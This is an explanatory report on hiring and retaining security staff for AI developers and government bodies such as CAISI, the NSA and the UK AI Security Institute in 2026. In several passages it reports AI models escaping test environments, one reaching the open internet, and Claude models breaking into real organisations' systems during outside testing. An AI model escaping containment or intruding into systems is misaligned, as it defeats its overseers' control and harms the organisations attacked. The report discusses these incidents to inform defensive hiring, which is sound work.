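A government can also make security compulsory, but the United States has mostly chosen not to. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly creates no power to license or approve models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers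 decline to take part. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, so the voluntary approach doesn't rule out government intervention.

Congress's researchers also warn that federal systems become a target when they hold sensitive details about models. The theft of background-check records from the US government's personnel office shows that the risk is realistic, so agencies need security engineers to protect what developers share with them.

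### The American bodies

**CAISSI.** The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, known until autumn 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests what models can do. It is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models (Edwards 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often give it versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, and some testing happens in classified settings.

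Most of its staff therefore measure how dangerous a model would be in the wrong hands rather than guard anyone's weights. A security engineer could still be very useful there, because somebody has to contain the models during tests. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited a report that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped from an outside tester's environment and reached the open internet.

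The US center for AI safety has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press article in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The article doesn't give a headcount. If each employee costs $200,000 including overheads, the budget would cover 50 people and leave nothing for computing.

The leadership has been unstable. Khanna wrote that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job in April after four days, and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The Commerce Department said it chose someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still onboarding (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall resigned in July, and NIST's director took over as acting head, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026).

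Applicants who want to publish should be cautious too. In June Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let the center publish its research, after reports that it had been ordered to stop. The center and the UK AI Security Institute still issued a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so any ban was incomplete then. But AP reported in November, citing two unnamed former officials, that publication had stopped and that the White House had asked the center's officials to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports an earlier claim, also from an unnamed official, that three senior staff would move there. Before accepting a job, candidates should ask who would supervise them in practice.

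A bill to write the center into law passed the House science committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also authorise funding, but a committee vote is an early step in passing a law.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's secret networks. Of the American bodies, it has the mission closest to defending AI developers against states. In June Trump directed it, through its AI Security Center, to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI, and he gave the same instruction to the defence and energy departments and the director of national intelligence. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists sharing threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, help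 with vetting staff and better protection for data centres as parts of this work. Only "willing" companies take part. Small Wars Journal gives a deadline of 120 days, which fell on 3 October, but no list of participating companies seems to be public.

The NSA's director also decides, after classified tests, which models are good enough at hacking to fall under the June order. Tim Kosiba, the deputy director, wants access to "all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. He didn't confirm that any developer had yet handed over an unreleased model.

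The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* describes a task force, staffed mainly by the AI Security Center's specialists, that will work out how to run commercial models on highly classified systems. Someone who joins to keep foreign states away from model weights could therefore spend a year helping the military deploy AI. The agency is also reorganising around new mission centres, including one for AI, and ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* reports that the structure should be fully working in January 2027. Anyone applying before then has reason to ask where the post will end up.

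The FBI investigates theft of trade secrets and spying inside the United States. It took over the case of the recorder in OpenAI's conference room when the company lacked the power to investigate further. It employs more than 35,000 people but doesn't say how many work on AI. New special agents must normally be between 23 and 36, so a 42-year-old cloud engineer would apply as a computer scientist, analyst or other professional employee.

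In November the Justice Department announced a task force on the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and others. The FBI and the department's National Security Division are members, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force mainly coordinates cases, and ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that it takes over the staff of an earlier AI task force. This may resolve overlaps between investigations, but it isn't evidence of a hiring drive.

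**CISA.** The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency protects civilian federal networks and helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. AI developers are a small part of its work, and much of its new AI role consists of using models to find and fix flaws in other organizations' software.

CISA has had the biggest swings in staffing. Roughly 1,000 people left in the first months of Trump's second term, and more than a third of the workforce had gone by the end of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The White House now says that CISA has added more than 200 people and expects to add over 400 more. If a third of the original 3,732 left and 200 arrived, about 2,700 people work there now, and adding 400 more would still leave the agency about 600 short of its old size.

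Trump announced the **Super Intelligence Force** in October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and it will review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The report is therefore due around the end of January 2027.

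Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes a coordinating body, not a research laboratory. There is no sign that it is recruiting security engineers, but it could still affect their careers because Kupor's office sets many of the rules on how agencies hire.

### The British bodies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier models, studies how to get past their safeguards and works on AI control. AP's comparison implies a budget of about $80 million a year, and the institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It looks like a much safer choice for someone who wants to do hands-on research in government than CAISI, which has a fraction of the money and no permanent director.

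The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, has a wider job. It advises companies, helps with serious incidents and publishes guidance, including guidelines on building AI systems securely. An engineer there might work with an AI developer one month and a hospital supplier the next, with access to intelligence that AISI's researchers would rarely need. MI5, a separate service, investigates spies.

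| Body | Pay | Nationality and vetting |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Federal pay bands | Usually US citizens; clearance for classified tests |
| NSA | Federal scale or equivalent | US citizens; Top Secret clearance and a polygraph (lie-detector test) |
| FBI | Federal scale; agents get extra for long hours | US citizens; Top Secret clearance |
| CISA | Federal scale, or a separate system for cyber specialists | US citizens; level depends on the post |
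| AISI | Packages of £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025 adverts | Civil service nationality rules, with some flexibility; basic checks, more for some posts |
| NCSC | Varies by post | British citizens; Developed Vetting, the UK's most thorough routine check |

The US Tech Force, run by the personnel office, is another way into several American agencies. It has hired nearly 500 engineers from the private sector to secure government systems. The June order told the office to expand its hiring route for cybersecurity specialists.

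### Getting a clearance

A government agency or contractor has to sponsor an applicant for an American security clearance, normally after a conditional job offer. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, arrests and drug use. Many of the questions go back seven or ten years. Investigators check the answers against records and interview the applicant and people who know them. An official then weighs the results under 13 headings, such as foreign influence, finances and personal conduct. Checks continue after the clearance is granted.

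A Secret clearance typically takes several months, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 study by the Institute for Law & AI, an American legal research group. A Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence sources can take from six months to more than a year. Even the faster hiring routes take three to six months. An applicant might wait six months to a year if the agency runs both processes at once, and well over a year if it runs one after the other. In September, about 250 of CISA's recruits were waiting for clearance.

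Few facts rule a person out automatically, but current illegal drug use does, including cannabis use in states that allow it. The FBI also turns away anyone who has used cannabis in the previous year. Past use is usually less of a problem than lying about it, since a false answer raises doubts about everything else on the form. Large unexplained debts and close ties to foreign officials are common reasons for refusal. Having a parent abroad often makes the investigation longer but doesn't rule a person out.

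British vetting has similar stages but a different obstacle, residence. Investigators need a record they can check, so they normally look for about five years of UK residence for Security Check clearance and ten for Developed Vetting. A British citizen who has spent the last eight years in California may find AISI much easier to join than the NCSC.

Applicants can save weeks by collecting old addresses, travel dates and referees' details before anyone asks. They shouldn't resign from their current job until the final offer arrives.

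### What the work pays

A detection engineer with ten years' experience might choose between Anthropic's detection and response job and a federal job in Washington at GS-14, a common grade for senior specialists. The federal pay figures come from the government's 2025 scale for the Washington area, and a 1% raise in 2026 barely changes them.

| | Federal GS-14 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Base salary range | $142,488–185,234 | $300,000–405,000 |
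| Midpoint | $163,861 | $352,500 |
| Five years at the midpoint | $819,305 | $1,762,500 |

The developer pays a little over twice as much, before any shares. The federal pension makes up little of the difference. Five years' service earns a pension of 5% of salary, about $8,200 a year from the age of 62. Over 25 years of retirement that is $205,000, less about $36,000 in contributions from the engineer's pay. The pay gap over the five years is $943,000. Promotion helps only a little, because the ordinary federal scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025. Special schemes can pay more, and Tech Force advertised roughly $150,000 to $200,000 when it began.

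A two-year stint would cost this engineer about $377,000 in salary. Some people will find that a reasonable price for work only a government can do, such as tracking a foreign service's attempts on several developers at once, but it's a poor deal for a job writing compliance reports. Candidates should find out which kind of work the post involves, though that is hard when the daily tasks are classified.

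### Bringing in specialists during a crisis

The Institute for Law & AI studied the narrower problem of how the US government would get expert help within days if, say, somebody stole a frontier model's weights or an AI agent spread out of control. Its researchers interviewed people in government, industry, universities and non-profits, and reviewed the legal routes for temporary hiring. They concluded that most of the necessary expertise is outside government and that existing routes are too slow to bring it in.

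They found three routes with some promise:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, non-profits and similar bodies lend staff and share the cost. It excludes for-profit companies, and so every large frontier developer.
- Agencies can appoint outside experts and consultants, including people from companies, but can't give them work that regular employees already do.
- Schedule A appointments allow a wider range of work, but the agency can't split the salary with the person's usual employer.

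None of them is fast. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so an expert who takes three to six months to hire could start work after a stolen model had lost much of its lead over open models.

Besides clearance delays, the study found that shares in AI companies create conflicts of interest, that hiring managers often can't judge technical candidates, and that agencies may compete for the same few people. It made six proposals, and the last column of the table adds the main difficulty each would leave unresolved.

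| Proposal | How it would work | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of current staff | Each agency lists its AI security skills and clearances | Adds no new people |
| National AI reserve corps | Experts get vetted and trained in advance, then serve for short periods | Employers need the same people in the same crisis |
| Contracts ready in advance | Contractors and experts stay on call | New contracts take a long time to set up |
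| Wider hiring powers | A new route for AI security talent, or lending by companies | Companies could gain influence over agencies |
| Faster clearances | More investigators, interim clearances, shorter look-back periods for drug use | Non-citizens still can't get one |
| Better hiring teams | Agencies employ recruiters who understand the field | Helps only if agencies build the teams beforehand |

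The researchers think the reserve corps is the only option that might be enough by itself. It would cut the delay most, since members would already have clearances when the crisis began. But the staff who know a breached model best work for its developer, which will be responding to the same breach. A reserve would probably have to rely on university and non-profit researchers, and on engineers from developers the attack had missed, who would then be examining a competitor's systems.

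The study's case against hiring a permanent team is only partly convincing. It argues that hundreds of specialists at private-sector salaries would cost too much. Paying 300 specialists $350,000 each would cost $105 million a year, which is ten times CAISSI's budget but a tiny share of federal spending. The study's argument that federal pay ceilings make such salaries nearly impossible is stronger, though Congress could change those ceilings.

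### Moving between government and AI companies

AI developers and government agencies both benefit when staff move between them. Developers get former intelligence officers to work on insider risk. Agencies get people who have run training clusters and can tell them which security demands would stop research and which would only annoy researchers. Officials can't take classified information to a new employer, but they can still use the judgment they gained from seeing it.

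The government's own cuts have so far done far more damage to its agencies than recruitment by AI developers, though the worry about recruitment is reasonable because a developer can double an official's salary. Anthropic and OpenAI have a few dozen counter-intelligence posts, far fewer than the number of staff CISA has lost. One former senior CISA official told Axios, in remarks repeated by IBTimes UK, that they knew nobody who had wanted to leave. Recruitment is a greater risk to small teams. If CAISI has around 50 staff, losing its five best evaluators would set it back badly.

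Conflicts of interest are harder to fix. US law generally stops officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so an engineer with a lot of Anthropic stock couldn't help evaluate Anthropic's models. Selling the shares became more practical when they started trading in November 2026, though staff may face limits on when they can sell. Permanent officials who have to sell can often postpone the tax, but temporary "special government employees" can't, and the study proposes that status for its reserve corps. A specialist joining for three months might have to accept a large tax bill or avoid work involving the company they know best.

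Former officials can never represent a company to the government on a specific contract, case or investigation that they worked on substantially. They can usually still do technical work for the company behind the scenes, so an evaluator may be testing a future employer's model. A sensible agency would ask its evaluators to report job talks as soon as they begin, and would then take them off that company's models.

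Politics can also block a move. Whichever account of Burns's four days is right, the agency lost a researcher with years of inside knowledge that it needed. Other specialists from developers may conclude that their last employer's standing with the White House matters as much as their skills. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that Clayton's appointment reflects a push to treat model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. If he is right, evaluation results will be classified, and outsiders will find it harder to check whether an evaluator went easy on a former employer.

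## Hiring senior security staff at an AI developer

An AI developer that hires an official away from a small government team may still be short of security staff. The size of any shortage is hard to judge because developers publish very little about their security teams and much of the public talk about scarcity comes from recruiters.

### How much demand there is

Anthropic's security team has the best-documented history. According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, it grew from Jeffrey Ladish and Ben Mann, both part-time, to a few dozen people under Jason Clinton, who had long experience at Google. Later public numbers include engineers whom the companies moved from other work, so they don't measure the size of the security team.

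| Date | Developer | Who the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic | Security team | 2, part-time |
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Security team | A few dozen |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Product engineers on loan, mainly for security | 150 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Production engineers moved to security | A quarter of them; no total given |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Dozens, then more than 100 |

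ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* gives Anthropic's August number. The share for OpenAI comes from one unnamed person in a Reuters report that NDTV carried. The November numbers come from Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, which summarises an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

In spring 2025, NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reported that Anthropic planned to build an in-house security team with expertise in incident response and "advanced persistent threats" (attackers, usually states, who stay hidden in a network for months). Anthropic already had a security team, so it was presumably adding a specialised group.

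The 150 engineers on loan were about 3% of the company's staff, or a little less. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the last 12 months, which implies at least 5,000 employees.

Nobody seems to have published a count of all the security vacancies at the main developers, and Revelio Labs' figures cover only counter-intelligence. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had senior security posts open, and during the year Anthropic also advertised posts covering data centres, server firmware and offensive hardware research. The adverts show that Anthropic was recruiting in several specialisms at once, but they don't show how long each post stayed empty, which would be much better evidence of a shortage.

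### Why general cybersecurity figures don't settle it

People often rely on figures for cybersecurity as a whole because they are easier to find than figures for AI developers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 183,000 information security analysts in 2024 and expected roughly 16,000 openings a year over the following decade. If the frontier developers together hired 500 analysts in a year, they would fill about 3% of those openings. They could therefore hire easily during a national shortage, because they can outbid nearly everyone, or struggle to hire while thousands of analysts were out of work, if none had the right experience.

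ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, estimated in 2024 that organisations worldwide needed about 4.8 million more security staff, on top of a workforce of 5.5 million. The estimate measures need rather than vacancies, and many organisations that need security staff have no money to hire them. ISC2's 2025 study dropped the estimate and focused on missing skills, which is closer to the problem an AI developer has.

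Pay differs a lot between the two markets, though the figures aren't like for like.

| Group | Pay a year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| US information security analysts, May 2024 | $124,910 | Median for the whole occupation |
| Detection and response engineer at Anthropic, January 2026 | $300,000–405,000 | Base salary in one advert |
| Top corporate security chiefs, November 2026 | $1 million–4 million | One recruiter's estimate, depending on stock awards |

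The last row covers large companies in general and comes from Kathy Lavinder, the recruiter whom The Straits Times quoted on counter-intelligence pay. The middle of Anthropic's range is nearly three times the national median. That gap doesn't prove that good security engineers are scarce, because a company with $6.6 million of revenue per employee would probably pay them well even if they were plentiful. Better evidence would be security engineers earning more than equally experienced software engineers at the same developer, but no such comparison seems to be public.

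### Why the posts are hard to fill

The best-supported explanation for the shortage of senior candidates is that few people have defended a large organisation against a state. People can only get that experience where states attack often and defenders sometimes catch them, mostly at intelligence agencies, the biggest cloud and software companies, defence contractors, and some banks and telecoms firms. RAND calls for this experience on the team at SL4, and 80,000 Hours also describes senior people as scarce. Nobody has counted the people who qualify, so this explanation rests on informed opinion. Experience of protecting frontier models is rarer still. Anthropic had two part-time security staff in 2022, so an employer that asks for ten years of such experience will find nobody who has it.

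Competition for the same people is plausible but less well documented. Christopher Falkenberg, who runs a risk-management firm, told Reuters that AI companies had "snapped up a lot of security talent". Clinton's move from Google is one example. Board and advisory appointments are not staff hires, which excludes Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director who sits on OpenAI's board, and two advisers to Anthropic, former CIA deputy director David Cohen and former NSA cybersecurity director Dave Luber. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes rival developers hiring AI researchers from one small pool, which only suggests what might happen with security staff. ASML's filings show that its security workforce has grown rapidly over a decade, which is firmer evidence that chip companies want these people too.

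The supply of experienced candidates also grew. More than a third of CISA's staff had left by the end of 2025, while AI developers were expanding. Many of those who left had spent years helping other organizations respond to attacks by states, so a developer that cannot fill a senior role should check whether it has considered them.

Clearance and nationality rules currently do little to limit hiring. They bind government agencies, but a private developer can hire a security engineer who would never qualify for the NSA. A developer does need someone who can receive classified warnings, and preferably two people, so that one can cover when the other is away. Work visas probably exclude more candidates than clearances do, but there don't seem to be figures for either.

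Candidates may also doubt that anyone will listen to them. Several people told Reuters that OpenAI's leaders had put speed ahead of staff warnings about security, and a former OpenAI researcher, Will DePue, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". These accounts give good candidates a reason to hesitate, but they don't show that people turn down jobs because of it. Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who turned down these jobs.

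There is some evidence that candidates respond to how a developer behaves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which he says makes those companies more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral source, and he is describing all recruits, not security staff in particular. Any developer could get better evidence than has been published so far by asking every security candidate who declines an offer why they did, even if it got only ten honest answers.

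The claim that managers with a research background can't judge security skill has indirect support from 80,000 Hours, the interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety* and the Institute for Law & AI's study of government hiring. None of this evidence comes from a frontier developer's security team, where an experienced chief can judge engineers' skill in interviews. The problem is more likely when a developer is choosing that chief, or when a small organisation is making its first security hire.

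### Writing the post around a threat

Employers can also cause their own shortage of candidates. Nobody qualifies for a job advertised as requiring ten years' experience in each of cloud, hardware, physical security, compliance, machine learning and management. Managers tend to write such adverts when they haven't decided what the new person is supposed to prevent.

A hypothetical developer with 900 staff wants to hire a senior person to control access to its model weights. It could start with one sentence describing an attack and derive the rest of the role from it.

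| Part of the post | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| Threat | A state service takes over one of the 140 accounts that can read unreleased weights |
| Result after a year | Only 25 accounts can read them, all through software that makes copying hard |
| Decisions the person makes | Who loses access, and when each exception ends |
| Essential experience | Has taken access away from people who objected; has worked on at least one intrusion by a state |
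| Learn on the job | How training runs work, and where they save checkpoints |
| Leave out | Certifications, compliance work, published AI research |

The last row probably widens the candidate pool more than a pay rise would. A hurried manager will skip the row on decisions, but a strong candidate will ask about it in the first interview.

Another post at the same developer might focus mainly on preventing an agent from escaping a test environment. It would require someone who understands how programs break out of isolation, and experience with sign-on systems would be almost no help.

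### Hire, retrain or contract

Whether an AI developer should hire a senior employee to address a threat depends mostly on how long the work will last, how much of the company's private knowledge it requires, and whether current staff could supervise it.

| Work | Sensible route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning defences against a state | Hire | The skill takes years to acquire, and the work never ends |
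| Removing old permissions on the training cluster | Retrain an infrastructure engineer | Someone who built the cluster knows what will break |
| Testing whether the defences work | Contract | An outsider hasn't grown used to the weak spots |
| Searching offices for listening devices | Contract, then hire if there are many sites | The equipment is expensive and one office needs it only occasionally |
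| Deciding which risks to accept | Hire | A contractor leaves before the consequences arrive |

One drawback of contracting is that even leading specialists can make mistakes. In the summer of 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems after what Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. ITPro reports that Irregular, a leading security company whose staff helped write RAND's levels, was the outside tester in all three "rogue AI" incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

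Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on "a failure of operational security" and partly on the models' own behaviour. Its outside testers must now run models in hardened environments without internet access and watch them continuously. Before testing begins, they must have the model look for flaws in the environment under close human supervision. A developer that contracts out testing still needs a senior employee to write rules like these and check that the contractor follows them.

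OpenAI's arrangement with Cathedral partly addresses this problem. Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's teams and use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. OpenAI's engineers can then see how an outsider approaches their systems, which a report alone would not show them.

### The 2026 reassignments as a test of retraining

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried retraining engineers for security work on a large scale. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it was seconding 150 product engineers, and OpenAI had reportedly reassigned a quarter of its production engineers the same month. Reuters' source described the OpenAI staff as production engineers, who usually keep live systems running, but Asianet Newsable called them product engineers, who build features for customers. The difference affects what the episode shows about retraining, because production engineers already do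 a good deal of security work.

ITPro lists changes that Anthropic made or planned across the company. Its computing clusters would block outgoing traffic by default, internal services would check identity more strictly, old services would be shut down, and fewer people and programs would have access to weights or customer data. The article doesn't specify which of these tasks the 150 engineers took on. A good engineer could do any of them with clear instructions from a specialist, but someone senior still has to decide on exceptions when a researcher reports that a download no longer works.

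By November, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur. If the 150 engineers had done all of this in the three months since the announcement, each would have fixed about nine issues a week. That rate is possible with AI tools, but it's an upper limit, since the permanent security team surely did some of the work and some of it may have been done earlier. The count also doesn't measure severity, and one forgotten account with access to the model weights is a more serious problem than a large number of outdated libraries.

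Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's business systems in early October, about five weeks after the secondment began. This is a weak argument against retraining, because the researchers came in through suppliers' software and Anthropic's monitoring detected some of their activity. Neither developer has published results from the same mock attack before and after its reassignment, the obvious way to measure the effect. The reassignments are good evidence that both companies believed ordinary engineers could be useful within weeks, but they don't show that those engineers could replace experienced security staff.

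Retraining may worsen the shortage of senior people for a while. If one experienced security engineer can direct and check the work of eight newcomers, the 150 engineers would need 19 supervisors. If Anthropic's team had only doubled from its 2024 size, to around 80, almost a quarter of it would be supervising instead of doing its normal work. The team is probably larger by now, but a smaller developer that copied the idea without enough supervisors would end up with many unchecked changes.

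Anthropic later moved staff into security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, and included some senior technical team leaders. These engineers know where the copies of the weights are and which restrictions would stop a training run. An outside hire might need months to learn this. Because not all of them are going to security, it isn't clear how many will protect weights.

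When seconded product engineers go back to building features, someone has to maintain what they built. The developer should name that person before the secondment starts.

### Assessing candidates

An AI developer could give each serious candidate a two-page description of a fictional company, including its systems, staff and enough budget for three security projects. The candidate has 90 minutes to choose the projects and name two risks to leave unaddressed. A researcher then objects that one of the projects will delay a training run by two weeks, and the candidate has to respond. Two assessors score the exercise separately before they discuss it.

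| What the assessors look for | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Cuts the list of accounts that can read the weights, since a thief needs only one | Recommends everything in a published standard |
| Attackers | Asks whether the company expects criminals or a state, and reorders the projects accordingly | Plans for "hackers" |
| The researcher's objection | Suggests doing it in stages, or an exception with an end date | Gives in at once, or quotes policy |
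| Limits of their knowledge | Names the part they would need help with | Claims to know chips, buildings and cryptography equally well |

At least one person assessing candidates needs real security experience. A developer with no such person on staff could borrow a security chief from a friendly company, pay a consultant for a day, or ask one of its advisers. A former cybersecurity director of the NSA, for example, is well placed to interview a candidate for security chief, even if he will never work on the team.

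*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company's hiring managers increasingly stress autonomy and judgment over technical expertise in a particular field. The study covered the company as a whole, so employers should be careful about applying this finding to security. Senior security staff need judgment about matters such as which strange login deserves a phone call at midnight, and they develop it largely by seeing many strange logins.

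Interviewers also shouldn't ask candidates how a previous employer protects its systems. According to Axios, Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it used internal Apple codenames to extract confidential information from people it was thinking of hiring. Asking about a fictional company instead avoids this legal risk and gives candidates a fair chance to show discretion. A candidate who volunteers the weak points of their last employer's network will probably do the same to their next employer.

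### From 200 applicants to one hire

Developers don't publish how many candidates they lose at each stage of hiring, so the numbers in this example are invented. A developer receives 200 applications for a senior security role, and ten of the applicants could do the job well.

| Stage | Candidates who remain | Of these, able to do the job | Able candidates lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 200 | 10 | |
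| CV screening | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Phone interview | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Practical exercise | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Final interviews and vetting | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Offer accepted | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CV screening removes 160 of the 199 unsuccessful applicants, including five of the nine able people whom the developer fails to hire. Able applicants are lost at this stage if a recruiter who knows the AI field looks for familiar company names and rejects, for example, an identity engineer from a bank.

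This loss also takes the least time to prevent. Reading 200 CVs for five minutes each takes about 17 hours. The phone interviews take another 40 hours at one hour each, the exercises 80 at five hours each, and the final interviews 60 at 12 hours each. An experienced security engineer could therefore read every CV in less than a tenth of the total hours. If that engineer kept eight of the ten able candidates and the later stages stayed the same, the developer would get an average of 1.6 acceptances from the same 200 CVs.

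Half of able candidates also get through the last stage, where a refusal is a bigger loss because the developer has already spent nearly 200 hours. If both finalists accepted, the developer would have two hires. This is a bigger gain than better screening brings, but it is harder to achieve because the developer would have to offer higher pay, a faster decision or a job with more power.

A developer may hire better people by changing whom it considers. Many of the best people are content where they are and never look at adverts, so 20 engineers recommended by trusted practitioners might include more strong candidates than 200 applicants. But a developer that relied on recommendations alone would soon have a team of people who had all worked together before and had the same blind spots.

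### Vetting and keeping them

Security staff need at least as much vetting as researchers, because many of them can read logs, change permissions or switch off alarms. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing warns of outside pressure on employees, and an administrator of the sign-on system would be an attractive target.

Senior security hires can start work before all their checks finish. In 2025, Anthropic planned several internal clearance levels, with a set of permissions for each role. Under a system like that, a new security chief can spend the first months interviewing staff and reviewing designs while the deeper checks continue, and may never need personal access to the weights. Telling finalists about this early also shortens the wait, during which a rival can make an offer.

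Keeping senior security staff is worth more than most employers seem to think. Suppose it takes six months to fill a post and four months for the new person to learn the systems. If they leave after 18 months, the developer gets 14 months of full work out of every 24, or 58%. Cutting the hiring time to four months raises this only to 64%, while keeping the person for four years instead raises it to 81%.

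There is little evidence about why security staff leave AI developers. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that Anthropic's filing includes the risk of losing key staff, but nearly every company that sells shares writes something similar. The researchers whom Axios describes want money, computing power and influence over what their company builds. For security engineers, the nearest equivalent to computing power might be other teams' time to fix the problems the engineers find. Developers could easily ask their security staff what they want before they decide to leave.

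The field is small, so a developer's bad reputation would spread quickly. If one ignores its security chief until he resigns, the next candidates for the job will probably have heard about it before a recruiter calls them.

### Whether AI tools reduce the number of people needed

If AI is going to replace security staff, Anthropic should be one of the first places where it does. In September 2026 Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code, and in the third quarter its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Mint. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

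More code also means more to protect. If AI tools let a security engineer check ten times as much code as in 2024, but every other engineer writes 45 times as much, each of those other engineers still takes up 4.5 times as much of the security team's time. Lines of code are a crude measure of that work, since many may be tests or short-lived tools, and a company about to sell shares has an incentive to publish a high number. But the agents add work too, because each one needs permissions and someone has to monitor what it does with them.

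Finding flaws has become much easier than dealing with them. When Anthropic (2026) announced a programme to help defenders, it said that vulnerabilities were easier than ever to find but that its earlier project with outside partners hadn't reduced cyber risk enough. The new programme sends engineers as well as models to the operators of critical infrastructure, which suggests that the models alone aren't enough. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention now limits what agents can achieve. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. A security engineer who can't read everything has to choose what to read, and choosing well takes experience.

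Anthropic's behaviour is the strongest evidence so far of demand for security staff. It moved 150 engineers towards security in the same quarter that Claude wrote nearly all the company's code, and added more people in November. This could be a one-off effort to fix old problems that the models had just revealed, in which case demand may fall once most of them are fixed. But Anthropic also plans to replace suppliers' software with its own, written with Claude's help, which suggests that demand will last because its staff will have to maintain that software for years.

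AI tools seem to be changing which people developers hire. According to The Geek's *ИИ меняет рынок труда*, a Russian summary of Anthropic's figures, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of the company's new technical hires within a year. The company attributes this partly to growth in its business departments and partly to coding tools that let non-technical staff build software. The figures cover all technical jobs, not security in particular. If security follows the same pattern, developers will compete even harder for senior people while training fewer of their successors. Clinton ran a reading group to train security engineers when Anthropic's team was still small. A developer that expects to need a senior engineer in 2031 could start a similar group now with some books and an hour a week.

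## Giving security staff authority, and judging it before accepting a job

How much a security chief achieves depends on their authority, meaning their power to get a problem fixed when someone else would rather wait. A developer can hire an excellent chief and then overrule them whenever a training run falls behind schedule. Candidates can tell little about this authority from a job title, and learn more by asking about five arrangements.

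| Arrangement | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The CISO reports to the executive who has to ship models | The CISO reports to the chief executive, or to someone with no release dates to meet |
| Access to the board | One presentation a year, edited by the boss | Regular meetings with directors, partly without other executives |
| Budget | Begs other teams for engineers' time | Has its own engineers and an agreed share of other teams' time |
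| Right to delay | Can advise against a training run or release | Can hold it for a few days, and only the chief executive can lift the hold |
| Protection for staff who object | Depends on the manager's goodwill | A written ban on retaliation, and a way to report around the manager |

The right to delay is the hardest to design. A security chief with an unlimited veto can say no without bearing any consequences, while one who can only advise is easy to ignore in a busy week. A reasonable compromise might be a 72-hour hold that the chief executive can lift early by signing a short note accepting the risk, since people tend to consider a risk more carefully when they have to accept it in writing.

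The hold also has to cover work inside the company, because blocking a release doesn't protect unreleased weights or stop an agent from escaping during a test.

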